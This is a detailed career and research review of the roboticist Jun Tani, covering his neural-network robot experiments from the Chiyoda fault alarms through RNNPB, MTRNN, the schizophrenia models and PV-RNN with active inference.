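# Jun Tani: career, collaborators and main works

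## From industrial engineering to robot research at Sony, 1981–2001

Jun Tani is a Japanese engineer who studies how minds work by building robots controlled by small neural networks that learn. He has been a full professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) since September 2017 and heads its Cognitive Neurorobotics Research Unit. He has also been a visiting professor at the Technical University of Munich since December 2019. His OIST profile, *Jun Tani*, lists interests ranging from developmental psychology and psychiatric disorders to consciousness and artificial life. He studies all of them by letting a robot learn, then examining the behaviour that emerges for a possible explanation.

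According to OIST's *Curriculum Vitae*, Tani received a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Waseda University in 1981, two master's degrees from the University of Michigan in 1988, one in electrical and one in mechanical engineering, and a Doctor of Engineering degree from Sophia University in Tokyo in 1995. He received the Michigan degrees during his years as an engineer at Chiyoda, a Japanese engineering and construction company (1981–1990), and the doctorate during his time at Sony Computer Science Laboratories (1993–2001). Between those two jobs, he was a researcher at Sony Corporation.

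### Prediction as an alarm

Neural networks first appear in Tani's publication list in October 1989, when he and four co-authors presented a paper at a workshop in Banff, Canada, on extracting rules from a trained network. A network can learn how a plant behaves from its operating records, but it spreads what it has learned over so many connections that an engineer cannot extract a rule from it. The Chiyoda group penalized complexity during training, so that weak connections disappeared and a "skeleton network" remained. A companion paper followed in November at a meeting of chemical engineers in San Francisco. In the newsgroup post *Re: extracting knowledge from layered NNs*, Joshi (1990), a chemical engineer at Washington University, reported that the group had removed 85% of the connections in a network for a felt factory and could then interpret what was left. Joshi thought the work useful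 in industry but did not think it addressed any fundamental issue.

A patent from the same group, *Method for recognition of abnormal conditions using neural networks* (Niida, Koshijima and colleagues, 1995), is closer to Tani's later work. Tani is one of its four inventors, and the Japanese filing dates from February 1990. Conventional alarms went off when a reading strayed too far from a fixed value, so they were little help during plant start-up or shutdown, when every reading is supposed to change. Matching readings against stored examples of faults requires a large library of faults. The patent instead describes a neural network that learned from records of normal operation to predict the next reading from the last few, for instance the current one and the four before it. The system compared each prediction with the actual reading and gave a warning if the gap exceeded the largest error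 remaining after training, or if a smaller gap persisted.

A network's prediction error is the difference between the sensory input it predicts and the input it then receives. At Chiyoda this error served as an alarm signal, and Tani's robots later learned from it.

At Sony Corporation, Tani wrote mostly about chaos, meaning behaviour that follows fixed rules but never settles into repetition. A 1992 paper proposed a search method, "chaotic steepest descent", which he later used for robot planning. Sony CSL's short biography, *Jun Tani*, dates the start of his research career to 1993, when he joined the laboratory, which Sony had set up in 1988. Judging by his publications, his research career began in about 1989.

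### A robot that has to remember

The robot experiments had begun by the time of the move. *Learning goal-directed navigation as attractor dynamics for a sensory motor system* (Tani and Fukumura, 1993) gives a Sony Corporation address, and Naohiro Fukumura co-wrote most of Tani's robot papers over the next few years. Their robot, Yamabico, was a small wheeled machine that moved at about 0.3 metres per second. Every 150 milliseconds, its laser range finder measured distances in 24 directions across a 160-degree arc in front of it. It had no map or position signal, and the experimenters had put no landmarks in the workspace.

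A fixed steering routine kept Yamabico from hitting obstacles by turning it towards the most open direction. Usually there was only one opening. When a second came into range, the robot had reached a branch, and the controller chose whether to keep to the current opening (0) or switch to the new one (1). At a dead end the robot turned round. A journey therefore reduced to a string of zeros and ones, and the learning concerned only that string.

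When two branches give the same readings, a controller that reacts only to the present reading will do the same thing at both, even if the task calls for different moves. Tani and Fukumura used a recurrent neural network, which can learn sequences because it feeds its own past activity back into itself. Some of its units, the context units, receive a copy of their own output from the previous step as input. Training adjusts the connections until these units store whatever part of the past the task requires, without anyone specifying what that should be.

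In *A Dynamical Systems Approach for a Learnable Autonomous Robot* (1995), Tani and Fukumura tested this with a task that requires memory. Yamabico had to alternate between driving a figure of eight and a single loop. Where the two routes part, the right choice depends on which one the robot has just driven. A trainer guided it from ten starting positions and supplied the correct choice at each branch. When the experimenters then started it from arbitrary places, it wandered for a while, because the context units began with arbitrary values, but it always settled into the trained cycle. Noise sometimes knocked it off course, but it returned to the cycle after a time.

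An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that a changing system settles into from many starting points. The simplest case is a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Yamabico's cycle is more complicated, and it belongs to the network and the room together, since each keeps influencing the other through the sensors and wheels. Tani and Fukumura also examined the network's activity at the deciding branch. The range readings there were noisy and did not show which route was due, but the context units had two clearly different patterns, so they held the memory, as Tani and Fukumura had expected. However, in workspaces with more rugged obstacles, the robot detected branches too erratically, and beyond a certain point the attractor broke down.

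### Planning by running predictions forward

A robot with one trained route is of no use when the goal changes. In Tani (1996), in *Model-Based Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation from the Dynamical Systems Perspective*, the network learned to predict the consequences of choices, whatever the goal. At each branch $n$ it received the sensory input $p_n$ (a compressed version of the range readings, plus the distance driven since the last branch), the choice $x_n$ and the context $c_n$. From these it computed the next context and a prediction of the next sensory input:

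$$c_{n+1} = f_c(p_n, x_n, c_n), \qquad \hat{p}_{n+1} = f_p(p_n, x_n, c_n).$$

Yamabico first wandered, choosing at random at every branch, while a computer recorded the choices and the readings that followed. Training then adjusted the network's connections to reduce the squared prediction error over the recorded sequences. The network was tiny, with 12 hidden units and four context units.

The network could run in two modes. In what Tani called open-loop mode, the robot drives, and the network receives a real reading at every branch and predicts one step ahead. In closed-loop mode, the robot stands still and the network simulates a journey by repeatedly using its own prediction as its next input, for any number of steps. The simulation only works if the context is right at the start, so Yamabico first had to drive in open-loop mode until it had made two good predictions in a row. Tani called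 a robot in that condition "situated".

Tani trained the network three times, with more data each time, and ran ten test journeys after each training. In each test, the network predicted seven branches ahead, and the robot then followed the same choices for comparison.

| Recorded steps in training | Average branches driven before situated | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 19.4 | 0.131 |
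| 102 | 9.6 | 0.072 |
| 193 | 5.2 | 0.009 |

With the smallest training set, the network could usually predict no more than three branches ahead and seemed to have memorized particular journeys. With the largest, it could predict sequences that were not in its training data. In one example it simulated the choices 1100111, and at the seventh step both the predicted reading and the context were almost the same as at the start, which meant the simulated journey had returned to its starting point. When Yamabico followed those choices, it drove a figure of eight and ended where it had started.

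In another trial Tani put an extra obstacle in the robot's way, and its predictions went wrong after the second branch. He removed the obstacle as the robot passed the fourth branch, and the predictions were correct again after the sixth, without retraining or resetting.

The obstacle trial illustrates two terms that recur throughout Tani's work. Top-down signals carry expectations and intentions towards the senses. In this trial, the context produces the reading that the network predicts. Bottom-up signals run the other way and correct the expectation. In Yamabico, the real reading made this correction directly as the robot drove, and the prediction error was used only in training. In Tani's later models, the prediction error is the bottom-up signal.

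Planning reverses the prediction problem. Tani gave the robot a goal in the form of the reading it would get on arrival, and the planner searched for a sequence of choices whose predicted last reading matched. It ran the network forward for up to 15 branches, measured the mismatch, and passed the error back through the sequence to work out how each choice should change. The quantity it minimised also included a penalty for distance and a term that pushed each choice towards 0 or 1. Simple downhill search gets stuck on mediocre plans, so Tani used the 1992 method, which varies the resistance to movement in a regular cycle so that the search settles on one plan, leaves it, and settles on another.

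In the test that Tani described in detail, the search produced four candidate plans for reaching a dead end, and Yamabico drove all four. Two were close to the best possible, one included a pointless loop, and the fourth led to the wrong place, where the readings happened to resemble those at the goal. The two good plans had slightly lower costs than the others, so a planner that picked the lowest-cost plan would have chosen one of them.

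It is less clear how much the chaos contributed. Tani conceded that random search would have worked perfectly on a problem of this size, and that there was no proof that chaotic search was more efficient than search with added noise. He based his case partly on other researchers' suggestions that brains exploit chaos when they search memory. He also found that the method needed tuning. With low damping the search was close to random, and with the highest setting he tried it produced only one plan.

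### Where symbols get their meaning

Tani presented all this as an answer to the philosophical problem of symbol grounding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning for the system itself, and not just a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". For example, a program can manipulate the token CORNER according to rules, but only the programmer connects it with corners.

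Some robots navigate by a graph of landmarks, which is a small grammar because it fixes which landmark can follow which. If such a robot misreads a landmark, the grammar may not allow the mistaken landmark at that point, which leaves the robot with no next state. Yamabico's network had learned an equivalent grammar from the robot's own journeys. Its "symbols" were clusters of sensory readings together with the context states that linked them. Tani argued that these were not arbitrary tokens, because the robot's contact with its surroundings had shaped them. They also vary continuously, as the readings do, so a slightly wrong reading need not make navigation fail.

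The argument depends on the attractor. Tani ran the trained network in closed-loop mode for 2,000 steps of random choices and plotted its context values. He repeated this from several starting values, and every run ended up on the same set of states. A network with a single attractor like this can start with the wrong context and still recover the right one, because regular readings from the room correct it. Tani compared this to entrainment, in which coupled oscillators settle into a common rhythm.

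The obstacle trial supports the claim about robustness well, but the claim about meaning is easier to dispute. In this system, a context state "means" the readings that will follow from it, and the experiment counts as grounding only if one accepts that as a kind of meaning. The failed plan shows how limited this meaning can be. The goal was specified only as a reading, so the system mistook another place with a similar reading for the goal. Tani himself called the process primitive. He added that the single attractor had appeared only after some trial and error, in a simple workspace, and would be harder to obtain in a complex one.

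### Letting the robot find the segments

Three years later, Tani himself raised a further objection. Yamabico's network made one prediction per branch, and a programmer had decided what counted as a branch. If symbols were meant to arise from the robot's own experience, the division of that experience into units should have arisen from it too.

Tani worked on this with Stefano Nolfi of the National Research Council in Rome. They presented the work in Zurich in August 1998, at the Fifth International Conference on Simulation of Adaptive Behavior, where it won the best paper award. They published a revised version as *Learning to perceive the world as articulated* (Tani and Nolfi, 1999). "Articulated" here means divided into parts, as speech is divided into words.

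They replaced the single network with five small recurrent networks that competed to predict the same stream of readings and movements. Each network had a gate whose opening set the weight of its prediction in the total. A network that had recently predicted better than the others had a wider gate and received a larger share of the correction during learning, so it improved further on the kind of stretch it already predicted well. The networks therefore specialised, and a boundary between segments was the moment when one network took over from another. No one had to define a corner or set a threshold for how sudden a change must be. A second level of five networks, sampling ten times less often, competed in the same way to predict the pattern of gate openings in the first level.

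This time the robot was simulated. It circled one room three times, passed through a door into a second room, circled that three times, and repeated this pattern for about 2,100 steps, learning as it went. Early on, one lower network handled both left turns and T-junctions. By the robot's second visit to the first room, a different network handled the T-junctions. In the end, four of the five lower networks each specialised in one situation: following a straight wall, turning left, turning right, or passing a T-junction. At the upper level, after about 800 steps, one network won whenever the robot was in the first room and another whenever it was in the second. The input did not label the rooms, so the upper level distinguished them by the order in which walls and turns followed one another.

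Tani and Nolfi explained the switching with the same idea as in the Yamabico analysis. When the upper networks ran on their own predictions, the two winning ones each produced a lasting rhythm, while the other three settled to a fixed point. A network won while its rhythm matched the incoming sequence, and lost when the robot changed rooms and the sequence no longer matched.

The two-room division appeared in only four of five runs with different starting conditions, and in one of those four the lower level had divided the movements differently. In the remaining run the lower networks never stopped changing, so the upper ones had nothing stable to learn. The system predicted but, unlike Yamabico, did not plan or act on what it had learned. Its signals also ran only bottom-up, so the upper level registered which lower network was winning, but its predictions did not influence the competition.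 Tani and Nolfi named this as a limitation and proposed adding a top-down path in future work.

Meanwhile, Tani had moved from range finders to cameras. *Dynamical Interactions between Learning, Visual Attention, and Behavior* (Tani, Yamamoto and Nishi, 1997) described a robot with vision whose recurrent network learned, a little at a time, the sequence of events it encountered. Tani drew on that robot in a 1998 paper on the self. In 2000 he won his second award for best paper, from the Japanese Neural Network Society. By then he had begun to publish with Masato Ito and Yuuya Sugita, who became two of his main co-authors after he left Sony for the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in 2001.

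## The RIKEN laboratory and robots that learn actions in levels, 2001–2012

From 2001 to 2012, Tani led the Laboratory for Behavior and Dynamic Cognition at the Brain Science Institute in Wako, near Tokyo, which was part of RIKEN, a large public research institute in Japan. The grants that OIST lists begin in 2006. Most of the money came from RIKEN, which provided 364 million yen between 2006 and 2011 and another 28.4 million through a competitive fund run by the institute's director. Three Japanese grants-in-aid added 28.6 million yen, and ITALK, a European project on language and action in robots, added 28,800 euros.

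Sony remained a partner and built the small humanoid robot that the laboratory used in its later experiments. Masato Ito, who worked in Sony's Digital Creatures Lab, shares five patents with Tani that were issued between 2008 and 2011. Tani, Nishimoto and Paine (2008) acknowledged Sony's collaboration in their review of the laboratory's work.

### Many movements in one network

In the system that Tani built with Nolfi, separate small networks specialised in different movements. This separation protects old skills when a robot learns new ones, but similar movements compete for the same network. At RIKEN, Tani stored all the movements in a single recurrent network and added a few inputs, called parametric biases, to select among them. This design is called the recurrent neural network with parametric bias, or RNNPB.

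The bias values normally stay constant while the robot performs one behaviour. A different set of values makes the same network settle into a different attractor, and so produce a different behaviour. Nobody chooses these values by hand. Training finds them together with the connection weights, by reducing the total prediction error over all the recorded behaviours:

$$E(W, p_1, \dots, p_s) = \sum_{k=1}^{s} \sum_{t} \lVert r_k(t) - o_k(W, p_k, t) \rVert^2$$

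Here $r_k(t)$ is what the robot sensed and did at step $t$ of behaviour $k$, and $o_k$ is the network's prediction of it. All the behaviours share the weights $W$, but each has its own bias values $p_k$.

After training, the weights stay fixed. To produce a behaviour, the controller sets the bias inputs to the values learned for that behaviour and runs the network. To recognise one, it searches for the bias values with which the network best reproduces the observed sequence. It does this by passing the prediction error back through the network to its inputs, much as Yamabico's planner did to find a route.

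Tani, Ito and Sugita (2004) related this double use to mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. The parallel is loose because, in the first tests with Ito, the robot recognised movements of its own arm while a trainer guided it by the handle.

The bias values also provided the top-down path that Tani's system with Nolfi had lacked. In Tani (2003), a higher network working on a slower timescale learned sequences of bias values and sent them to a lower network, which turned each set of values into a movement. The lower network also sent signals to the higher one.

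Tani and Ito (2003), in *Self-Organization of Behavioral Primitives as Multiple Attractor Dynamics*, examined the lower network alone. They guided a robot arm with four joints through five movements. In three, the arm reached a position and stopped, and in the other two it swung back and forth. One network with 20 hidden units, eight context units and four bias inputs learned all five. When Tani and Ito switched the bias values, the arm changed from one swinging movement to the other and then to a reaching movement.

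They then altered one of the rhythms and adjusted the network's four bias values, but not its weights, to match. When they lengthened the rhythm's period by 30%, the network's period lengthened by 27%. When they reduced the size of the swing by 30%, the network's swing shrank by only 5%.

Other bias values produced movements that no one had taught. In some ranges the movement changed smoothly with the bias values, and in others a small step changed it abruptly. Tani and Ito thought this could be useful in pet robots, which could surprise their owners with new movements. The drawback is that the new movements are unpredictable. Tani and Ito attributed this to the training set, because reaching and swinging share little that the network could generalise from. They expected bias values to map onto movements in an orderly way only where the training behaviours were related.

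### Sentences and actions

Language has that kind of order because the same verb combines with many nouns. This is the basis of compositionality, the ability to recombine learned parts into new wholes. In *Learning Semantic Combinatoriality from the Interaction between Linguistic and Behavioral Processes* (2005), Sugita and Tani tested whether a robot could acquire some of this ability without a programmer defining any of the words.

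Their robot had wheels, an arm and a colour camera. It faced a red object on the left, a blue one in the centre and a green one on the right, and could point at, push or hit each one. Three verbs and six nouns made 18 two-word sentences, two for each of the nine actions. The objects stayed in this order, so "red" meant the same thing as "left", "blue" the same as "center", and "green" the same as "right". The robot received the words as nine arbitrary symbols.

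| Verb | red / left | blue / center | green / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| point | trained | trained | held out |
| push | held out | trained | trained |
| hit | trained | trained | trained |

Sugita and Tani trained the robot on 14 sentences and held out four: "point green", "point right", "push red" and "push left". These four were two pairs of synonyms, so the robot could not work out any of them from an equivalent sentence in its training.

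One RNNPB learned the sentences as sequences of words, and another learned the actions from recordings that the experimenters made by steering the robot with a remote control. Whenever a sentence and an action belonged together, training pulled their bias values towards each other. For the sentence's values $p_s$ and the action's values $p_b$, the updates were

$$p_s \leftarrow p_s + \delta p_s + \gamma_L (p_b - p_s), \qquad p_b \leftarrow p_b + \delta p_b + \gamma_B (p_s - p_b).$$

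The $\delta$ terms reduce each network's own prediction error, and the constants $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_B$ set the strength of the pull. In the test, the language network inferred bias values from a sentence, and the action network used those values to control the robot.

The robot carried out all 18 sentences correctly, including the four new ones. It had already practised all nine actions, but it had practised pointing at green and pushing red only without a sentence. It therefore had to generalise the link between sentence and action, but did not have to invent a movement. Sugita and Tani repeated the experiment three times with other sets of four sentences and found a similar organisation each time. Performance declined gradually when they held out more than four sentences.

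Two control experiments help explain the result. When the language network was trained alone, it arranged its bias values in a regular pattern, in which the six nouns formed the same shape for every verb. The action network trained alone formed nine clusters, one for each action, but without that regularity. When the two were trained together, they shared one arrangement, in which the actions took on the regular pattern of the sentences and synonyms moved close together because they went with the same action.

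Sugita and Tani argued from this that "red" had no meaning by itself in the system, only in relation to pointing, pushing and hitting. They therefore questioned the usual view that a sentence gets its meaning from the meanings of its words, and suggested that symbol grounding might be a pseudo-problem. The evidence also allows a more conventional reading. If replacing "red" with "green" shifts the bias values in roughly the same way whatever the verb, that shift could reasonably be what the noun contributes.

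The language was also very simple. Every sentence had a verb followed by a noun, the experimenters divided the sentences into words for the robot, and the robot never had to distinguish colour from position because the layout was fixed. Sugita and Tani acknowledged that they had shown only a minimal kind of combination and had not tested a larger language with nested sentences. Tani's group returned to the problem in an experiment published in 2025.

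### Fast and slow units

In Tani's two-level model of 2003, a designer still had to build one network for movements and another for their order. Yamashita and Tani (2008) asked in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model* whether the levels could form inside a single network if some units changed more slowly than others. Their model is the multiple timescale recurrent neural network (MTRNN).

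Each unit $i$ has an internal state $u_i$ and a time constant $\tau_i$. At every step it keeps part of its old state and replaces the rest with new input:

$$u_i(t+1) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau_i}\right) u_i(t) + \frac{1}{\tau_i} \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_j$ is the activity reaching it from unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that connection. Yamashita and Tani gave the fast units a time constant of 5 and the slow ones 70. Suppose both kinds start at zero and receive the same constant input. After $n$ steps, a unit has covered a fraction $1 - (1 - 1/\tau)^n$ of the distance to its target. After five steps, this is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, for the fast unit and only about 7% for the slow one. The robot's network took a step every 150 milliseconds, so the fast unit needed three quarters of a second to reach 67%. The slow unit would need nearly 12 seconds, long enough to span several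 movements.

The robot was a Sony humanoid about 50 centimetres tall, fixed to a stand in front of a workbench with a nine-centimetre cube on it. It had to learn five behaviours:

- lift the cube and lower it three times
- move it left and right three times
- move it backward and forward three times
- touch it with one hand
- clap three times.

An experimenter taught these behaviours by guiding the robot's hands, with the cube in five positions for every behaviour except clapping. The network had 100 input-output units, 60 fast context units and 20 slow ones. The slow units were not directly connected to the inputs and outputs, so they could affect movement only through the fast units.

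The experimenters selected a behaviour by setting the slow units to a particular starting state. Ryunosuke Nishimoto and Tani had shown in 2004 that a recurrent network can learn to produce different sequences from different starting states. Yamashita and Tani trained the network five times, starting from different random weights each time. In four of these runs the robot passed every test, and in the fifth it passed about 95% of them.

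When the robot moved the cube up and down, the activity of the fast units repeated with each movement. The pattern shifted with the cube's position on the bench but kept the same shape. The activity of the slow units changed gradually over the whole behaviour without repeating, and hardly depended on the cube's position. These gradual changes seemed to drive the switch from one movement to the next. Yamashita and Tani concluded that the fast units encoded reusable movements, or "primitives", and the slow units encoded the order of those movements.

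If so, a robot should be able to learn a new sequence without relearning the movements. Yamashita and Tani froze all the connections except those of the slow units and trained the network on two new combinations: up-and-down followed by left-and-right, and backward-and-forward followed by a touch. The robot performed both perfectly, and the fast units' patterns for the individual movements stayed much the same. The network still needed training on each new combination, whereas Sugita and Tani's robot had responded correctly to new sentences without further training.

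To test whether the difference in speed mattered, Yamashita and Tani kept the fast time constant at 5 and varied the slow one, training the network five times at each setting. Learning error on the five original behaviours was significantly higher when the slow constant was equal to the fast one or twice as large than at the standard ratio of 14. When the two constants were equal, performance on the new combinations declined much more. Performance was clearly better once the ratio exceeded five. Yamashita and Tani suggested that this threshold might match the ratio between the length of a whole behaviour and that of a single movement.

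The comparison is good evidence that different timescales helped, since the rest of the design stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that they were enough by themselves to create the levels. Yamashita and Tani had put the goal into the slow units only, given it the same value wherever the cube stood, and left those units without a direct connection to the senses. They acknowledged that all these choices might have encouraged the division of labour. The comparison also measured learning error, which shows how well a network learned but not how it divided the task among its units.

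They offered the model as a possible explanation for how the brain organizes movement. Areas of the cortex that control movement seem to handle different levels of an action, yet they connect to one another in both directions, and most of them project directly to the spinal cord. Differences in timescale could produce levels of function without a strict anatomical hierarchy. However, the model has only 180 simple units, so it provides little evidence of whether the brain works this way.

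The tasks limit what these experiments can establish. The arm learned five movements, the wheeled robot nine actions and the humanoid five behaviours, all from demonstrations by people who had decided where each behaviour began and ended. The humanoid's head tracked a red mark on the cube automatically, so the network received two numbers for the cube's position and no image. Success meant reproducing what the trainer had done. The experiments show that such networks can form reusable parts when the training data contain them, but not that they would find useful parts in a long, unedited record of a robot's activity.

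### Disturbing the links between levels

Yamashita and Tani next used the division into levels to model schizophrenia. One theory attributes the illness to faulty communication between brain regions, particularly between the front of the brain and regions further back. In *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia* (2012), they reproduced such a fault in a humanoid robot by disturbing the links between fast and slow units.

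The robot had to lift and lower a cube three times when the cube was on the left, and move it backward and forward three times when it was on the right. An experimenter moved the cube between the two places without warning, so the robot had to detect the change and switch tasks. The network was an MTRNN with two bias units attached to its slow units, whose state represented the robot's current intention.

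The network now used prediction error during action as well as in training. At each step, it compared its predictions for the last 25 steps with what the robot had sensed, and adjusted the bias values to reduce the error. When the cube moved, the error rose, the bias values shifted, and the robot switched to the other task.

Once the network had learned this, Yamashita and Tani added random noise to the connections between its fast and slow units and ran 30 trials at each noise level. With mild noise, the robot generally appeared to behave normally, but prediction error rose from time to time although the cube had not moved, and this sometimes caused the intention state to switch. With severe noise, the robot froze in one posture or repeated the same action many times, because the network had settled into a fixed point or a closed cycle.

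Yamashita and Tani compared these results with symptoms at different stages of schizophrenia. An error signal with no outside cause might give a patient the feeling that "something is wrong", which psychiatrists call delusional mood. A change of intention that the patient did not initiate might feel like control by an outside force. The robot's frozen postures and repeated actions resemble those of some patients with severe, chronic illness.

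A model like this can show that a proposed mechanism can produce a certain pattern. Here, mild damage produced hidden disturbances, and severe damage of the same kind produced visible ones. The errors also came and went, which might help explain why patients feel a loss of control only at times. The review *Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders* (2021) credits the model with exploring a process spread across a whole network in a real environment, which is hard to do with other kinds of model.

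The experiment cannot show that patients' symptoms arise in this way. Yamashita and Tani did not fit the model to measurements from patients, and they chose random noise because it was one of the simplest ways to simulate disconnection. They added noise only to the links between levels, so noise elsewhere might have had similar effects. They also suggested that the same account might apply to autism, obsessive-compulsive disorder and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which makes it less specific to schizophrenia. The claims about experience are the most speculative, because an observer can measure a switch in two bias values, but nothing in the experiment indicates that the robot felt it.

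### The people around the laboratory

Yamashita continued with psychiatric models and by 2018 was working at Japan's National Center of Neurology and Psychiatry. That year, Idei, Murata and colleagues, including Yamashita, Tani and Tetsuya Ogata, published *A Neurorobotics Simulation of Autistic Behavior Induced by Unusual Sensory Precision*. They used a humanoid robot to model autism as a disturbance in how the brain estimates the reliability of its senses.

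Ito took the RNNPB from the robot arm to Sony's humanoid, first for imitation games between the robot and a person (2004) and then for handling objects (2006). Nishimoto's work on starting states led to experiments in which a humanoid learned several goal-directed actions in one network. Both men joined Jun Namikawa and Tani in a study of teaching as a two-way process, *Codevelopmental learning between human and humanoid robot* (Tani, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2008). A human tutor physically guided the robot as it repeatedly attempted a task, until it mastered it.

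Namikawa worked more on the underlying methods, including ways for networks to divide a sequence into parts and to imitate partly random sequences. That work led to *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour* (Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani, 2011), which Tani later used in his account of free will.

Hiroaki Arie worked on how robots come up with actions beyond those they were taught. His papers with Tani and Shigeki Sugano cover learning from reward (2007), new goal-directed actions (2009), and imitation by combining simpler movements (2011). Sugano had earlier worked with Ogata and Tani on robots that learn while cooperating with people, for example when a robot and a person find their way together. Ogata later applied the RNNPB to imitation, to predicting how objects move when a robot handles them, and to translating in both directions between sentences and arm movements.

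Tani and Kazuo Okanoya studied the Bengalese finch, a songbird that sings its notes in complex sequences. With colleagues, they traced connections between the brain regions that the finch uses to learn and produce song. With Yamashita, they also built neural network models of how a young finch learns its song (2008) and how fixed rules and random noise together could generate the variable order of the notes (2011).

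## KAIST and OIST since 2012, and robots that handle uncertainty

Tani left RIKEN in 2012 to become a full professor of electrical engineering at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in Daejeon, South Korea. From 2014 to 2017 he was also a visiting professor at Waseda. He became an adjunct professor at OIST in 2017, then took up his present post there that September.

At RIKEN, Tani's humanoid robot had received a cube's position as two numbers, but much of the KAIST work used moving images instead. In 2015 Minju Jung, Jungsik Hwang and Tani published a network that learned from images of action sequences and organised itself in both space and time. In 2018 Minkyu Choi and Tani published a visual model based on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its internal state. Hwang, Choi, Ahmadreza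 Ahmadi and others applied predictive coding to imitation between a robot and a person. Ahmadi and Tani had asked in 2017 how a recurrent network could imitate movements that vary between performances, and this problem led to the main model of Tani's years at OIST.

The Cognitive Neurorobotics Research Unit continues the RIKEN and KAIST laboratories. According to OIST's *Cognitive Neurorobotics Research Unit*, the group wants to understand how innate structure helps an agent develop cognition from limited experience, and how social understanding arises through interaction with others. It also wants to explain subjective experience, including consciousness and free will, and to find mechanisms behind schizophrenia and autism. Its stated purpose is to understand human beings more deeply, "rather than simply creating another smart machine-learning robot".

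### Why a single prediction is not enough

Suppose a situation leads to a 1 in 70% of cases and to a 0 in the other 30%. A network that gives one prediction and minimises squared error will learn to predict 0.7, which never occurs. If 0 means passing an obstacle on the left and 1 means passing it on the right, a value in between steers the robot towards the obstacle. The network can avoid averaging by memorising its training sequences, or by imitating their randomness with chaotic dynamics, but neither gives it an estimate of how uncertain the next step is.

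Shingo Murata, Tani and others began work on this in 2013 with a network that output a variance as well as a mean. The network's internal units remained deterministic, because no one knew how to pass errors back through a random variable. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling solved that problem the same year by writing the random value as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise from a fixed distribution. A network can then learn the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ in the usual way.

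In *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition* (2018), Ahmadi and Tani built this method into a network with fast and slow layers, the predictive-coding-inspired variational recurrent neural network (PV-RNN). They published the journal version in 2019. At every step the network makes two estimates of its random variables. The prior, $p$, depends only on the network's past state. The posterior, $q$, also depends on the observations.

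PV-RNN predicts sensory readings instead of taking them as inputs. It compares each prediction with the actual reading and passes the error back to adjust the posterior. During training, it also adjusts the connection weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the robot keeps revising its posterior for the last few steps as new readings arrive. Yamashita and Tani's model of schizophrenia had revised its bias values in much the same way.

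### Free energy and the weight on the prior

The quantity that PV-RNN minimises is a form of free energy, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed as the basis of perception, learning and action in the brain. In a simple form it is

$$F = \sum_t \Big( \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big] \Big).$$

The first term is the squared difference between the reading $x_t$ and the prediction $\hat{x}_t$. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the posterior is from the prior, and $w$, which Tani's group calls the meta-prior, sets how heavily the formula penalizes that difference. Friston's standard formula has no adjustable weight on this penalty.

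A case with one random variable shows what $w$ does. Let the prior have a mean of 0, let both distributions have a spread of 1, and let the prediction equal the posterior mean $\mu$. The penalty is then $w\mu^2/2$. If the sensor reads 1, the network minimises $(1-\mu)^2 + w\mu^2/2$, which gives $\mu = 2/(2+w)$. With $w = 0.1$ the estimate is about 0.95, close to the reading. With $w = 2$ it is 0.5, and with $w = 18$ it is only 0.1, so it stays near the prior mean.

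During training, $w$ also affects what the prior learns. Ahmadi and Tani tested this with a small machine that repeatedly produced a 1, then a 0, then a random digit (1 with a probability of 70%). They trained seven networks on the same ten sequences of 24 digits, each with a different $w$. The table shows five of the networks, and its last column shows how far each network's probabilities of 12-digit strings differed from those in the training data.

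| $w$ | Average step at which a copied sequence first went wrong | Mismatch in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 5.040 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 2.276 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 0.068 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.148 |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 5.607 |

With the largest weight, the network memorized the sequences. Its spread $\sigma$ shrank almost to zero, and when it ran freely, its output varied because of chaos instead of noise. With the smallest weight, the prior was trained so weakly that it stayed close to its random starting values, and the network broke even the fixed rules. With a weight of 0.025, the network learned where the uncertainty was, as its spread was large mainly at the random digit.

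The same pattern appeared with hand-drawn circles, figures of eight and triangles, which followed one another partly at random. After fitting the first half of each of 32 test sequences, the best network predicted the next shape correctly every time and the next three shapes in 59% of cases. The networks with the largest and smallest weights predicted all three shapes correctly in 41% and 9% of cases, respectively.

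The best weight here was 0.00025, a hundred times smaller than for the digits. Ahmadi and Tani could find it only by trying several values, and their attempts to let the network learn $w$ failed. They also stated that PV-RNN was not a model of the brain and did not explain any neurological data. Results from PV-RNN robots are therefore evidence about what this kind of computation can do, and any claim about brains needs separate support.

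Later work changes the weight while the network is running. Henrique Oyama, Takazumi Matsumoto and Tani used this approach to model lapses of attention in *Modeling Autonomous Shifts Between Focus State and Mind-Wandering* (2024), where a high weight favours imagery from the network's own expectations and a low weight favours perception. In *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026) tried it on a humanoid robot while a person moved its arms. The system tended to switch to a low weight when the average error over the last 100 steps was high, and to switch back when the error fell. During periods of low weight, it predicted the coming movement better and the robot's motors conflicted less with the person.

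Oyama and colleagues chose the two weights and the thresholds for switching between them, although they call the switching autonomous. One of the three researchers also acted as the human partner. In the least structured of their three tasks, the network could mispredict what the person would do next even when it fit what it had just sensed.

### Planning by active inference

A robot can reduce prediction error by revising its expectations or by acting so that its sensory input matches them. Active inference treats both as ways of minimising free energy. To plan, the robot replaces the observation with a goal. The network predicts a future, measures how far it differs from the goal, and passes that error back to adjust the posterior at every future step. After many rounds, the predicted future includes a sequence of joint angles that the robot can use as motor commands.

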